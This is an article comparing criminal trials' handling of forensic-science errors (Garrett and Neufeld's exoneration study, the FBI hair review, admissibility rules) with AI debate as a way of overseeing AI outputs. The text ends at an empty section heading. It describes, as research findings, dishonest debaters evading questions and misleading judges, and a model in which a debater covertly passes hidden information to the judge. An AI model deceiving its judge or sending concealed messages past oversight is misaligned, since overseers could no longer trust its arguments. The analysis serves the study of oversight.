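# Whether Opposed Advocates Expose Errors in AI Outputs: Evidence from Forensic Science at Trial

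## How a trial and an AI debate are each supposed to catch errors

In an adversarial contest, opposed parties argue before someone who decides between them. Criminal trials take this form in common-law countries such as England, the United States and Australia, and since 2018 researchers have proposed it for checking the work of AI systems. In both settings, the person who decides often cannot assess the matter alone. A juror does not know how to compare two fingerprints, and someone who asks an AI system for a long proof may be unable to tell whether it is sound. Both procedures therefore depend on parties with opposite interests revealing each other's mistakes, at least most of the time, to a person who could not have found them.

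### The debate proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) addresses a weakness in training AI systems by human approval. People can reward good answers only if they recognise them, and some answers have flaws too subtle for people to notice. The paper proposes AI debate, a game between two AI systems before a human judge (the debate judge). Both debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and the debate judge decides which debater gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, meaning one debater's gain is the other's loss, so neither benefits from letting the other's mistakes pass.

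Irving and colleagues give the example of a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when the losing side has no argument left that it expects to change the judge's mind. The debaters never mention most of the relevant considerations, such as the beaches in Bali or the case for Hawaii. They follow a single path through a very large tree of possible arguments, and Irving and colleagues treat the result as evidence about the whole tree. Similarly, one game between two strong Go players is evidence about an opening move that a spectator could not evaluate. The inference requires strong debaters, because if Bob had not known about expedited passports, the judge would have chosen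 Alaska for a bad reason and had no way of noticing.

AI debate depends on what the paper calls its central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, honesty is the best way to win, and systems trained to win will learn to be honest. Irving and colleagues offer some evidence for the claim but say that whether it holds in a given setting is an empirical question.

Irving and colleagues also give a mathematical reason for hope. Suppose, for illustration, that Alice says there are 78,500 prime numbers below one million, when there are 78,498. The judge cannot count them, but Alice must also say how many are below 500,000, which fixes her figure for the upper half. Since her total is wrong, at least one of the halves is wrong, and Bob points to it. Alice then has to split that half in the same way. The judge only checks that her figures add up until, after about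 twenty halvings, the dispute is about a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime. Irving and colleagues show that with perfect play on both sides, a judge with modest computing power can settle any problem in the class PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve in limited memory however long it takes. A judge who checks one proposed answer without an opponent's help can settle only problems in NP, the class whose solutions are quick to verify. Computer scientists believe NP is smaller than PSPACE, though the proof does not depend on this. The paper presents the result as an analogy, since its Bob has unlimited computing power and always knows which half contains the lie, whereas a defence lawyer does not.

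The paper's one formal experiment used images of handwritten digits. The judge was a simple image classifier that saw only six pixels of each image. With pixels chosen at random it named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing the pixels, and the dishonest one had to commit to a false digit in advance, the honest debater won on 88.9% of the images. Neither debater could misreport a pixel, which is a large help to the honest side. Later experiments with language have had mixed results, and the skill of the judge seems to matter: *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* is one of several works to stress a minimum level of ability,

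 an idea that this 2025 overview traces to work by Irving and Amanda Askell, while *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) carries its finding in its title.

### The route through a court

The comparison between AI debate and courts dates from the original proposal. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), OpenAI's shorter account for the public, Amodei and Irving likened the debaters to expert witnesses arguing to convince a jury. In the full paper, Irving and colleagues wrote that a better understanding of when legal arguments reach the truth would help people design debates.

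Forensic evidence goes through more steps before a decision than a debater's statement does. Police officers collect traces at a scene, and a forensic analyst, an expert who examines physical evidence such as hair, blood or fingerprints, tests them and writes a report. The prosecution must then make disclosure to the defence, which means handing over the data and notes behind the report and any findings that count against its conclusions. The trial judge rules on admissibility, or whether the jury may hear the evidence. If the evidence is admitted, the prosecutor questions the analyst in court, and the defence lawyer then cross-examines the analyst, asking questions designed to expose weaknesses. The defence may also call a rebuttal expert to contradict or qualify the analyst's testimony. The trial judge instructs the jury, the jury decides, and a convicted defendant may appeal.

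In *The Cool Crucible*, Edmond and San Roque (2012) examined these safeguards mainly in Australian courts and argued that each depends on the others. Trial judges admit doubtful evidence because they expect cross-examination to expose it, and appeal courts assume that the jury understood what it heard. Most prosecutions also end before trial, often in a guilty plea, so in most cases nobody cross-examines the analyst.

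Lawyers have long trusted cross-examination above all else. John Henry Wigmore, the American scholar of evidence law, called it "the greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth". Epstein (2009), in *Cross-Examination*, searched a database of American court decisions for that phrase in January 2007 and got 483 hits, the earliest from 1908. In a passage that Stryker (1952) quotes at length in *Cross-Examination*, Wigmore supports the claim by saying that experienced lawyers have probably never doubted it. Their confidence is weaker evidence than it sounds, because lawyers seldom find out which verdicts were right.

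Stryker, a trial lawyer, wrote that a cross-examiner can hope to make the witness modify a claim, draw out something helpful, show that the witness is mistaken, or discredit the witness personally. He called the discovery of truth the only legitimate object of a trial, but later in the same article he called persuasion the lawyer's sole object in the courtroom. Adversarial theory reconciles the two by expecting truth to emerge when two advocates argue for opposite sides, and the zero-sum reward in AI debate rests on the same expectation. Epstein quotes the legal historian John Langbein, who called the two-party system a "poor proxy for truth-seeking".

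Langbein's history, as Epstein recounts it, also suggests that cross-examination is better suited to exposing lies than sincere mistakes. English courts came to accept cross-examination by the defence in ordinary criminal cases in the 1730s, when bounties for convictions and deals with accomplices had given witnesses strong reasons to lie. Questioning can expose a paid liar's motive and may reveal contradictions in the story, but an analyst who sincerely overrates a method has no such motive and no invented story.

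American law nonetheless relies on cross-examination to test analysts' evidence too. In *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts*, decided by the US Supreme Court in 2009, prosecutors had used three sworn certificates from a state laboratory to prove that a substance was cocaine, and no analyst came to court. Five of the nine justices held that the certificates were testimony and that the defendant had a right to confront the people who wrote them. SCOTUSblog's *Law need not bow to chemistry* reported that the majority expected cross-examination to weed out incompetent analysts as well as fraudulent ones. The ruling lets the defence question analysts, but it does not ensure that the defence knows what to ask.

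### Four conditions for correcting an error

The contest can correct an error in one side's case only if the opponent sees the data behind the claim, recognises the error, and raises it, and the judge or jury then believes the opponent.

Edmond and San Roque note that the state almost always collects and tests the traces, and that a defence expert often cannot repeat a test because the sample has run out or nobody will pay. Debate experiments usually give both sides access to the data. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, for instance, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) gave both debaters the full text of a short story that the judge could not read.

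Recognising the error takes expertise. LSU Law's *Cross-Examination* says that the theory of relentless questioning assumes adversaries know the technical details well enough to recognise the truth when it appears. Hamer and Edmond (2020) argue more generally in *Forensic Science Evidence, Wrongful Convictions and Adversarial Process* that courts in an adversarial system trust the parties to present reliable evidence, and that this trust is often misplaced with forensic science.

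An opponent may also have the facts and ability needed to expose an error and still argue about something else. Edmond (2019), in *Forensic science and the myth of adversarial testing*, studied reported decisions on fingerprints found at crime scenes. For more than a century, every challenge concerned legal procedure or what the prints meant for the case. The first challenge to the examiners' accuracy came in 2015. Court records alone rarely show whether lawyers failed to recognise such a problem or recognised it and chose to argue something else.

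Whether a judge believes an opponent who alleges an error depends partly on whether the opponent can show exactly where it is. In their *Writeup* of debates that OpenAI ran between people in 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe dishonest debaters who ignored questions, pretended to misunderstand them, or steered the discussion away from the weak part of their argument. The judge also needs something concrete to check. Irving and colleagues observe that debating whether a coin landed heads or tails is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin.

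A worked example shows how the conditions combine. The percentages are invented for illustration, and each applies only to the errors that got past the condition before it. Say the opponent sees the relevant data for 80% of errors, recognises 50% of those, raises 90% of the ones it recognises, and convinces the judge in 70% of the cases it raises. Then the share corrected is

0.80 × 0.50 × 0.90 × 0.70 = 0.252,

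or about 25 errors in 100. None of the four figures looks disastrous, yet three quarters of the errors survive. The table gives the result of making one condition perfect while the others stay as they are.

| Condition made perfect | Errors corrected per 100 |
| --- | --- |
| None | 25.2 |
| Seeing the data (80% to 100%) | 31.5 |
| Recognising the error (50% to 100%) | 50.4 |
| Raising it (90% to 100%) | 28.0 |
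| Being believed (70% to 100%) | 36.0 |

Perfect recognition would double the number of errors corrected, while a perfectly combative opponent would add fewer than three corrections. The weakest condition also limits the total. If the defence sees the data behind only one error in ten, the contest can correct at most one in ten, however good the cross-examination is. Even with all four conditions at 90%, only about 66% of errors are corrected (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.656), so about a third get through.

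The arithmetic so far counts only the benefits of having an opponent. An opponent who wants to win will also attack true claims, sometimes successfully. Wigmore conceded that a skilful cross-examiner may "make the truth appear like falsehood", though he thought that proper control could remedy the abuse. If there are 900 true claims alongside the 100 false ones, the opponent attacks 30% of the true claims, and the judge wrongly accepts one in ten of those attacks, then the judge rejects 27 true claims as well as 25 false ones. The judge makes 102 mistakes in total, counting the 75 false claims still accepted, compared with 100 if the judge had accepted every claim.

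Making the judge more suspicious of all evidence does not help. If the judge accepts 90% of sound attacks instead of 70%, but also 30% of unsound ones instead of 10%, corrections rise to 32 and wrongful rejections to 81. The judge needs sensitivity, the ability to tell sound evidence from unsound, rather than general doubt. A study that counts only how often jurors or debate judges reject bad evidence therefore cannot establish that a contest works.

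Even when the judge reaches the right verdict, a debater may have used the debate for another purpose. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) points out that a debater can usually win with any of several true arguments, and can choose among them for reasons of its own. In the paper's mathematical model, a debater shades its reports by amounts too small to affect who wins, and in doing so passes the judge information about a separate matter that the judge never asked about. The amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. This is a theoretical result about one protocol, but it shows a limit of the four conditions, which concern only whether the judge reaches the right answer to the question in dispute.

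### Where the two settings differ

Evidence from courts needs adjusting before it is applied to AI debate, because the sides in a criminal trial are unequal. Edmond and San Roque describe a state with a near monopoly on many kinds of forensic expertise, facing defence lawyers who are often overworked and short of money. A defence lawyer's failure to spot a bad hair comparison may therefore be due more to limited legal aid than to a flaw in adversarial contests. In AI debate, the designers can use the same model for both sides. Irving and colleagues regard rough equality as necessary, because a much stronger debater might lie in ways that its opponent cannot refute. But two copies of the same model are likely to miss the same errors.

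The parties in court also have fixed positions, whereas the debaters in the 2018 proposal choose their answers and may agree. Irving and colleagues counted this as an advantage because no debater is assigned a falsehood to defend. Many experiments assign the answers instead. Michael and colleagues gave one debater the right answer and the other a wrong one, which makes their debates more like trials than the original proposal. They compared debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argues unopposed for one answer, which is wrong half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that much everyday AI use also has this structure, since a person decides whether to accept one model's answer.

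A larger difference is how the decision is used. A jury gives one verdict about one defendant. Irving and colleagues intended the debate judge's decisions to train the debaters over thousands of rounds, after which the system can answer without a debate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) partly follows this plan by using a critic's arguments to help a weaker judge decide which of a stronger model's answers deserve reward.

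To be useful, a debate that is repeatedly used to train AI debaters must correct a larger share of errors than a trial must. A court that corrects 25 errors in 100, and wrongly rejects few true claims, still does better than a court that corrects none. But consider the simplest case of training, in which the judge must choose between an honest and a dishonest debater and any uncorrected falsehood wins. At a correction rate of 25%, the dishonest debater wins three times in four, and the reward teaches both debaters to lie. Honesty wins more often only if the four chances multiplied together exceed one half, which requires about 84% on each if they are equal. Above that threshold, repeated training helps the judge, because debaters who expect to be exposed stop making false claims.

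Forensic analysts also learn from repeated appearances in court, but they may learn the wrong lesson. Edmond and San Roque found that analysts often cite their experience, and courts' past acceptance of their evidence, as proof that their methods are reliable. When a weak challenge at trial misses an error, the court's acceptance of the evidence can make that error seem more credible in later cases.

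Finally, the prosecution in a criminal trial must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, while the defence can win without proving anything, as long as a reasonable doubt remains. This rule is meant to reduce wrongful convictions, even though it leads to some wrongful acquittals. A debate judge who has to pick the better of two answers gives neither debater that advantage, so a doubt that would be enough to acquit a defendant may only change how likely the judge thinks each answer is. Accuracy rates from debate experiments usually count both kinds of mistake equally, so they don't measure success by the standard of a criminal trial, which treats a wrongful conviction as the worse error.

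## What the trial record shows about missed forensic errors

Courts rarely learn which of their verdicts were wrong. In one group of American cases, however, police had kept semen, blood or hair from the original investigation, and laboratories could test it for DNA years after a jury had convicted. When the result cleared the prisoner, researchers could search the trial transcript for misstatements by the forensic analyst and see how the defence had responded.

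### Invalid testimony in 137 trials

*Invalid Forensic Science Testimony and Wrongful Convictions* (Garrett and Neufeld, 2009) was the first study of this kind. Garrett is a law professor, and Neufeld co-founded the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted prisoners. By January 2009, DNA testing had exonerated 232 people in the United States. Garrett and Neufeld identified 156 whose trials had included forensic testimony, and obtained transcripts of 137 trials in which the prosecution had called an analyst. Of the 137 convictions, 128 involved a sexual assault and ten led to death sentences.

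The study classed testimony as invalid if its conclusion misstated the data or had no data behind it. It did not assess whether the analyst's method was sound, or whether the analyst had made a laboratory mistake or was lying. Even so, it found invalid testimony in 82 trials, 60% of the set. The testimony came from 72 analysts, who worked for 52 laboratories, practices or hospitals in 25 states. A few analysts gave evidence repeatedly, including Fred Zain of West Virginia, who testified in six of the trials. But 61 of the 72 gave invalid testimony in only one trial in the set, so a few analysts can't account for the result.

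The 60% figure also understates how often incriminating testimony was invalid. In 22 of the 55 trials with only valid testimony, the analysts reported nothing that pointed to the defendant. Without those 22 trials, the share with invalid testimony rises to 82 of 115, or 71%.

Garrett and Neufeld divided the invalid testimony into six types. Some trials contained more than one type, so the counts add up to more than 82.

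| Type of invalid testimony | Trials | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Presenting an uninformative result as incriminating | 48 | Gary Dotson: 11% of men could be the semen donor, when any man could |
| Explaining away a result that pointed to innocence | 23 | Paul Kordonowy: bacteria might have produced a blood type that he did not have |
| Giving a wrong figure | 13 | Perry Mitchell: the analyst halved a correct 35% to 17.5% because only men produce semen |
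| Giving a figure with no data behind it | 5 | Jimmy Ray Bromgard: a 1 in 10,000 chance that the hairs were someone else's |
| Describing a probability in words, with no data behind it | 19 | Calvin Scott: only a remote chance that another person had similar hair |
| Stating that the trace came from the defendant | 6 | Ray Krone: his tooth caused the bite mark |

Some of these errors can be understood without scientific training once someone points them out. In Mitchell's case, 35% of men and 35% of women had the relevant blood characteristics. The question already concerned only men, so halving the figure was a mistake. The analyst in Kordonowy's case offered a subtler excuse. Edward Blake, a forensic scientist who later reviewed the case, observed that if bacteria could produce false blood types in this way, nobody could trust blood typing in any sexual assault case.

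Both authors had represented some of the exonerees, and the law students who checked their classifications knew what the authors had decided. However, the authors set their protocol in advance, outside scientists reviewed the categories, and the transcripts went online for anyone to check.

### The Gary Dotson case

An Illinois jury convicted Gary Dotson of rape in 1979, and he was sentenced to 25 to 50 years in prison. His accuser later said she had invented the rape to hide consensual sex with her boyfriend, but the governor refused to pardon Dotson. In 1988, DNA testing excluded Dotson as the source of the semen and included the boyfriend. In 1989, Dotson became the first person in the United States to be exonerated by post-conviction DNA testing.

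The prosecution's analyst at trial, Timothy Dixon, had used serology, which in these cases meant testing body fluids for blood-group substances. About 80% of people have these substances in their saliva, semen or vaginal fluid as well as their blood. Dixon testified that Dotson and the semen donor both had type B, which 11% of white people share. The jury could infer that the test ruled out the other 89% of men.

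Dixon left out that the accuser also had type B. The sample mixed her fluids with the semen, so the test could detect type B but could not show whose it was. If the sample contained too little semen, her type would hide the donor's, whatever his type was, an effect serologists call masking. Nobody had measured the amount of semen, so the correct statement was that any man could have been the donor.

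Suppose the other evidence had left a juror thinking the semen was equally likely to be Dotson's or another man's. If 11% of other men would match, a match raises the odds that it was Dotson's from even to about 9 to 1, so the juror should be about 90% sure it was his. If the accuser's type masked the donor's, the test would have given the same result for any man, and the juror should have stayed at 50%.

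Dixon also found type A substances in several stains on the accuser's clothes. Neither the accuser nor Dotson had type A, so this pointed to someone else. Dixon told the jury to draw no conclusion, because dust, wood, leather or detergent might have caused the reading. Blake later explained that testing the cloth beside a stain would have shown whether the cloth was contaminated. In Garrett and Neufeld's account, Dixon raised a possible distortion here, where it helped the prosecution, after ignoring one that would have helped Dotson.

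A defence lawyer who understood masking could have exposed the first error by asking for the accuser's blood type and how it affected the 11% figure. Masking was well known in the 1980s, and a 1984 FBI handbook described the difficulty of testing mixed stains. Yet Garrett and Neufeld found errors of this kind in 46 of the 57 trials with invalid serology. At least one analyst understood the point but applied it selectively. In January 1990 David Brody, of the Boston police, told the jury in Marvin Mitchell's trial that the stain might have been too diluted to show Mitchell's blood type, so the absence of that type did not exclude him. Eleven months later, in Neil Miller's trial, Brody said that only a man with type O could have left the stain, and that about 45% of the population had that type.

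Dotson's accuser had identified him in court, and Garrett and Neufeld accept that the jury might have convicted him without the 11% figure. Jurors don't explain their verdicts, but in Willie Davidson's case a judge sat without a jury and explained the verdict aloud. He relied on the victim's identification and the scientific evidence. He cited a figure of 42% for men with Davidson's characteristics, which should have been 100% because of masking, and said that the figure alone did not settle the matter.

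### The FBI's review of hair testimony

In microscopic hair comparison, an examiner compares more than 20 features of a hair from a crime scene with those of a sample, often about 50 hairs, from a known person. If they look alike, the examiner can properly say only that the person could be the source, because nobody has data on how many other people's hair would also look alike.

The FBI began reviewing its examiners' testimony on hair comparison after three men convicted partly on such testimony were found innocent. It worked with the US Department of Justice, the Innocence Project and the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers. *Microscopic Hair Comparison Analysis and Convicting the Innocent* (Cole, Weinstock Paredes and colleagues, 2023) reports that the first results, in 2015, covered 268 cases in which examiners had given hair evidence against a defendant. Reviewers found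 erroneous statements in 257 of them, or 96%. By 2018 they had covered 484 cases, and the rate was 93%. The Los Angeles Times' *FBI admits it gave flawed hair-analysis testimony in hundreds of trials* (2015) reported that 26 of the 28 examiners in the FBI's hair-comparison unit had overstated matches in favour of the prosecution, over more than two decades before 2000.

The reviewers sorted the errors into three categories. As Wisconsin Watch's *Hair analysis* (2017) explains, some examiners said or implied that a hair could have come from only one person, and others attached a probability to the match. In the third category, examiners cited their experience, such as how rarely they had seen similar hairs from different people, as if it measured their accuracy.

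The 96% figure is the rate of erroneous testimony, not the rate at which examiners wrongly linked hairs. An examiner could exaggerate the strength of a correct match, and most of the 257 defendants have not been exonerated. Kaye (2015), in *Ultracrepidarianism in Forensic Science*, also doubted that the figure was a valid and reliable measure of exaggeration. He questioned some of the reviewers' decisions and called for them to open their materials to outside researchers. The FBI never published the review as a study.

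Even if the true rate was well below 96%, the review helps show whether being challenged at trial changed how examiners testified, which exonerations cannot reveal. It selected cases for their hair testimony rather than for proven innocence, and it covered examiners who testified repeatedly. If defence lawyers had regularly exposed these exaggerations, and prosecutors had lost cases as a result, examiners would have had a reason to stop. Instead, nearly the whole unit carried on for more than twenty years. Exposure must have been too rare, or have mattered too little to the outcome, to change what examiners did.

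The adversarial process, which is supposed to remove exaggeration from testimony, may even have added some. Cole and colleagues report that erroneous statements were 86% more common in the FBI examiners' trial testimony than in their written reports. They think pressure to convict is the most plausible explanation. Lawyers' questions could also have contributed, since an examiner can stop at "could be the source" in a report but must respond when asked at trial how likely that is. Two former heads of the FBI hair unit said they had not been properly trained to answer that question.

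The pattern was different outside the FBI. Cole and colleagues examined exonerations recorded by the National Registry of Exonerations, a university-run archive of known American cases. They found erroneous statements in 39% of the cases in which state or local examiners had linked hair to the defendant. They may have missed some errors because they lacked complete transcripts for most of their cases. Garrett and Neufeld, who had the transcripts, found invalid hair testimony in 25 of 65 trials (38%). This only partly confirms the first result because the two sets of cases overlap.

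So in most of the state and local cases, an innocent person was convicted after an examiner followed the FBI's rules. Saying that a hair is "consistent with" the defendant's may be accurate and still mislead jurors who don't know how weak that evidence is. At Steven Avery's 1985 rape trial, the analyst conceded that many people's hairs are consistent with one another and that she could not give a probability. The jury still convicted Avery, who was innocent of that rape. A debate judge who only looks for false statements would have found nothing wrong with her testimony.

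### Errors beyond the witness box

Studies of transcripts cannot detect an error that happened before the trial. Morgan (2023), in *Wrongful Convictions and Claims of False or Misleading Forensic Evidence*, looked more widely, at 1,391 forensic examinations in 732 cases. The National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the US Department of Justice, commissioned the work and summarised it in *The Impact of False or Misleading Forensic Evidence on Wrongful Convictions* (2023). All the cases came from the National Registry of Exonerations, which had already listed false or misleading forensic evidence as a factor in each.

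Morgan found a forensic error in 635 of the cases and 891 of the examinations. He used five categories:

- misstatements in a forensic report
- wrong identifications or classifications
- erroneous testimony
- errors by lawyers or trial judges
- failures to collect, examine or report evidence.

Wrong identifications by forensic scientists accounted for a minority of the errors. Among 204 serology examinations, 68% had some error connected with them, but only 26% involved a wrong identification or classification. For hair examinations, the figures were 59% and 20%. Bite marks were an exception, with wrong identifications in 73% of 44 examinations. All 130 examinations of seized drugs had errors, but 129 of those errors came from test kits used in the field, not from laboratory work.

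Morgan studied cases that someone had already flagged for bad forensic evidence, so these percentages are not error rates for forensic science. The study does show the range of places where an error can enter. A cross-examiner may be able to correct an exaggerated probability during the trial, but has little chance of discovering that the police never collected a sample.

Morgan also concluded that most of the errors in hair testimony were consistent with the standards of the time. If so, a defence lawyer with a manual from the period might have found nothing to object to. Cole and colleagues describe a more divided field, in which a leading hair researcher argued as early as 1976 that examiners should never claim to have identified the source of a hair. On their account, a lawyer who knew where to look could have found this criticism, but a jury would have had to weigh it against the FBI's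 own practice.

The number of DNA exonerations that involved bad forensic evidence is disputed. In 2017 Gerald LaPorte compared two lists of the same 342 cases. The Innocence Project counted forensic science as a factor in 157 of them (46%), and the Registry in 133 (39%). The two organisations spent five years reconciling their records. *The Contribution of Forensic and Expert Evidence to DNA Exoneration Cases* (Cole, Meterko and colleagues, 2022) reports a forensic contribution in 39 of the 46 disputed cases reviewed. By then the Registry held more than 3,200 exonerations of all kinds since 1989 and was adding almost one every working day.

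### Why exonerations give no catch rate

A catch rate is the number of errors that a contest exposes, divided by the number of errors that enter it. Exoneration records cannot provide either number. Every exonerated defendant was first convicted, so the records omit cases in which the defence exposed the error and won an acquittal. A court system that is good at exposing errors could therefore have the same exoneration record as one that is bad at it.

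| | System A | System B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Innocent defendants tried on erroneous forensic evidence | 1,000 | 125 |
| Errors exposed, leading to acquittal | 900 | 25 |
| Wrongful convictions | 100 | 100 |
| Later exonerations, at one in ten | 10 | 10 |
| Catch rate | 90% | 20% |

A researcher who read the ten transcripts from either system would find an uncorrected error in every one.

Exonerations also come from an unusual minority of wrongful convictions. As Cole and colleagues explain, a DNA exoneration is possible only if the perpetrator left enough biological material and everyone agrees that whoever left it committed the crime. The material must also have gone without adequate testing before the trial, survived in storage, and given a clear result afterwards. Rapes by a single stranger fit these conditions better than most crimes. A robbery or a drive-by shooting may leave no DNA,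 so the same mistake by a hair or firearms examiner in such a case would probably never be discovered.

Most of the 137 trials also took place in the 1980s, before DNA testing was common. Today a laboratory would probably test the semen before trial, and Dotson's case would turn out differently. But Garrett and Neufeld also found invalid DNA testimony in three of the 11 trials that included such testimony, so the problem is not confined to older methods. A small number of exonerations from recent trials would not prove that courts have improved. Across all types of case, about nine years pass between conviction and exoneration, so many errors from the past decade will not have surfaced yet.

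It is also hard to establish what caused the convictions. The National Institute of Justice's *Wrongful Convictions and DNA Exonerations* cites a warning by the criminologist Jon Gould and his colleagues that without a control group, researchers may mistake features of these cases for causes. Garrett and Neufeld made a small comparison, using 30 transcripts from Missouri, Texas and Virginia in which defendants had been convicted of similar crimes in the same period and DNA had not exonerated them. Nineteen of the 30 (63%) contained invalid testimony, compared with 60% of the exonerees' trials.

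Most of those 30 defendants were probably guilty. Thirty transcripts are too few for a precise comparison, but they suggest that invalid testimony was common in serious trials at the time, whether or not the jury went wrong. That weakens the claim that it caused the wrongful convictions. But the finding is discouraging for the adversarial contest, because it suggests that invalid testimony also reached juries in cases that nobody had selected for a wrong verdict. The comparison leaves out acquittals, so we cannot calculate a catch rate from it either.

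To measure how often the defence exposes forensic errors in real trials, researchers would have to choose a set of cases before knowing the verdicts, include the acquittals, and retest the physical evidence in every case. They would then know how many errors had reached trial and could read the transcripts to see how many the defence had exposed.

### Guilty pleas

Even that study would miss the many convictions that follow a guilty plea. Garrett and Neufeld, citing Garrett's earlier research, report that plea bargains account for 68% of murder convictions and 84% of felony rape convictions. Among the first 200 people exonerated by DNA, only nine had pleaded guilty. The transcripts therefore come from the minority of cases that were contested at trial.

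The possibility of a trial might still protect a defendant who pleads guilty. If the defence lawyer can see that the forensic evidence is weak, the prosecution may have to offer a better deal or drop the case. But this works only if the lawyer finds the weakness before the plea. In one case that Cole and colleagues describe, five men, including Kenneth Kagonyera, pleaded guilty in connection with the same murder, although DNA testing had excluded all five. Kagonyera had asked for the results, but none of the men's lawyers received them.

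FBI hair examiners exaggerated less in their written reports than in court, so a defendant who pleaded guilty after reading the report may have faced a more accurate claim than a jury would have heard. The report would still have left out how many other people had similar hair, and nobody would have cross-examined its author.

### Failed contests and missing ones

A defender of adversarial procedure can reply that these cases do not test it, because a contest requires a capable opponent and most of the exonerees did not have one. Garrett and Neufeld describe the defence as typically an "unarmed adversary". Few defendants had an expert of their own, and their lawyers rarely cross-examined analysts about the invalid part of their testimony. Of the four conditions for correcting an error, most of these challenges failed one that comes before the jury has to decide whether to believe the challenge.

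The 82 trials do not prove that opposed advocates cannot expose forensic errors. Nobody tried to expose most of these errors, so the trials are poor evidence about what a skilled challenge would achieve. But the reply does not account for the convictions that followed a real challenge. In Jerry Watkins's trial, the analyst blamed bacteria for a blood type that should have excluded Watkins. His lawyer asked whether the laboratory had grown any cultures to check. It had not, and the jury convicted Watkins anyway. Gerald Davis was also convicted, even though a defence expert told the jury that the semen could not have come from him. These cases show that a challenge is not always enough, though they are too few to show how often challenges fail.

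The reply is also a large concession, because courts rely on cross-examination in ordinary cases, with ordinary lawyers. If a well-equipped defence exposes 80% of errors but only one defendant in ten has one, such defences expose only 8% of errors overall. A procedure should not get credit for errors it would have exposed if people had carried it out properly.

This distinction is somewhat encouraging for AI debate. A developer can supply a capable critic in every debate, whereas no legal aid budget has paid for a capable defence in every case. But the developer can also save money by debating only a small sample of answers or by using a weak critic. Errors could then go unchallenged, as they can when a defendant pleads guilty or the defence lacks the means to contest the forensic evidence.

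### Experiments with known answers

Experiments on AI debate can measure the share of errors that are caught, which the trial record cannot show. The experimenters know the right answer before the debate starts, so they can count both the false answers the judge rejects and those the judge accepts. If a dishonest debater defends a false answer in 200 debates and the judge rejects it in 150, the catch rate is 75%. The digit experiment by Irving and colleagues gave a figure of this kind, which no study of exonerations could yield.

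Experimenters can also measure an opponent's effect by removing the opponent. Michael and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, where a single consultant argues unopposed. This gave them the comparison group that research on exonerations lacks. If judges reject 75% of false answers after a debate and 60% after a consultancy, the opponent has raised the rejection rate by 15 percentage points. Experimenters can also measure the judge's sensitivity by including right answers as well as wrong ones.

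However, these experiments cover only questions whose answers somebody already knows. Experimenters also tend to assign the falsehood, so they measure how well a judge copes with a debater who has been told to defend a wrong answer. Dixon's 11% was different because it came from an expert doing routine work, it contained a correct population figure, and nobody had told the defence there was an error to find. A high catch rate for assigned falsehoods might not carry over to errors like that. Developers could test conditions closer to Dixon's by collecting mistakes that a model makes unprompted on questions with known answers, mixing them with its correct answers, and counting how many of each the critic attacks and the judge rejects.

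## Deciding what may be put before the judge

A trial judge can keep a forensic error from the jury by ruling the evidence inadmissible. Garrett and Neufeld report that in the trials of people later exonerated by DNA evidence, judges rarely gave any relief, even when the defence challenged invalid testimony. American rules for screening evidence have become stricter over the past century, but this has not always changed how judges rule.

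### The American screening rules

American courts admit most relevant evidence, meaning evidence that makes a disputed fact even slightly more or less likely. A trial judge may still exclude relevant evidence if the danger of misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value. Expert testimony must also pass a separate test.

The oldest version of that test comes from *Frye v. United States*, a 1923 murder case. James Frye wanted an expert to tell the jury that a blood-pressure test, a forerunner of the polygraph, showed he was telling the truth. The trial judge refused, and a federal appeals court upheld the decision because the method had not gained "general acceptance in the particular field in which it belongs". Under *Frye*, a trial judge has to find out whether specialists accept the science but doesn't have to understand it. The outcome therefore depends heavily on who counts as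 a specialist. If the field is bite-mark comparison, most of those who accept the method also practise it. Several states, including New York and Illinois, still use a form of this test.

*Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a civil case about birth defects that two families blamed on a drug for morning sickness, replaced *Frye* in the federal courts. The Supreme Court told trial judges to assess for themselves whether an expert's reasoning was scientifically valid and fitted the facts of the case. They could consider whether anyone had tested the method, whether other scientists had reviewed it, how often it gave wrong results, whether any standards governed its use, and whether specialists accepted it. Chief Justice William Rehnquist, who dissented in part, did not think judges had to become "amateur scientists". The majority was counting on the two sides to contest the evidence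 at trial, and described cross-examination, contrary evidence and careful jury instructions as "the traditional and appropriate means of attacking shaky but admissible evidence".

Many forensic analysts relied on training and experience, so prosecutors could argue that *Daubert* covered only science and did not apply to them. The Supreme Court ended that argument in *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), in which an engineer blamed a burst tyre on a defect, by extending the trial judge's duty to every kind of expert. But it also let judges choose which of the *Daubert* questions to consider. A judge could still approve a method because courts had long accepted it, without asking whether anyone had measured its error rate.

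Federal Rule of Evidence 702 now sets out the test. Under the text in force since December 2023, the party offering an expert must show that four things are more likely than not:

- the testimony will help the jury
- it rests on sufficient facts or data
- it comes from reliable principles and methods
- the expert's opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

Furman (2026), the federal judge who chairs the drafting committee, explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that the rule changed because many courts had been treating its requirements as questions of weight, meaning how far the jury should believe the evidence, when they are conditions for admitting it at all. If a trial judge thinks there is a 40% chance that an analyst's method is reliable, the judge must exclude the testimony under the amended text. Previously, the judge might have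 admitted it and told the defence to raise its doubts in cross-examination.

Rule 702's fourth requirement covers mistakes like the one in Gary Dotson's trial, where the blood-typing method was sound but the analyst's conclusion was not. Garrett and Neufeld wrote in 2009 that there had traditionally been almost no oversight of what analysts said in court once a trial judge had approved their method. But the rule binds only federal courts, and states prosecute most violent crime.

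### How trial judges applied the rules

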